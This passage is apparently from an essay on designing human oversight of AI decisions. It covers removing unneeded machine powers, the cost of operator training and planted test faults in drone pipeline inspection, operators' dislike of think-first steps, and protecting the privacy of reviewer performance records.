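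These approaches compete for money but can be combined. The company should first remove powers the machine does not need, then automate the checks that a program can do reliably. It should give people the remaining decisions if tests show that their involvement improves the results. If it doesn't, and the machine is not good enough to act alone, the company should not use the machine for that decision. The law or public opinion may require a person even where tests show no gain in accuracy, for example when a court sends someone to prison. That person's job is to hear the defendant and answer for the decision, and the court should not treat their involvement as protection against the machine's errors.

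### Cost, dislike and surveillance

In the drone design, the operator spends 70 minutes of each shift on practice, test images and reviewing results, which costs about $7,000 in operator time over 100 days. These measures pay for themselves if they prevent one missed fault that would cost more than that. The case for them is weaker where errors cost little, so a company that uses AI to draft lunch menus has no reason to plant errors to test whoever checks them.

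People also tend to dislike designs that make them think before seeing the machine's answer. A company can reserve these steps for serious decisions and tell operators how many errors these steps prevent. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the answer. This gives them more control, though some may ask for it immediately.

Surveillance is a harder problem. Records of how long someone looked at an image, or how many planted faults they missed, show whether oversight works, but a manager can also use them to decide who loses their job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this danger and warn that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve their score. Operators whose pay depended on their scores on test images would learn to recognise the tests.

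The pipeline company could reduce these risks by showing each operator their own results and managers only the team's average. A safety officer outside the line of management could see individual results and arrange training, and the company could delete those results after three months. It can't promise that results will never affect anyone's job, because an operator who keeps missing most faults after training should not be reviewing pipeline images. It should therefore agree with its operators on what counts as failing and how to challenge a result before it collects any data.
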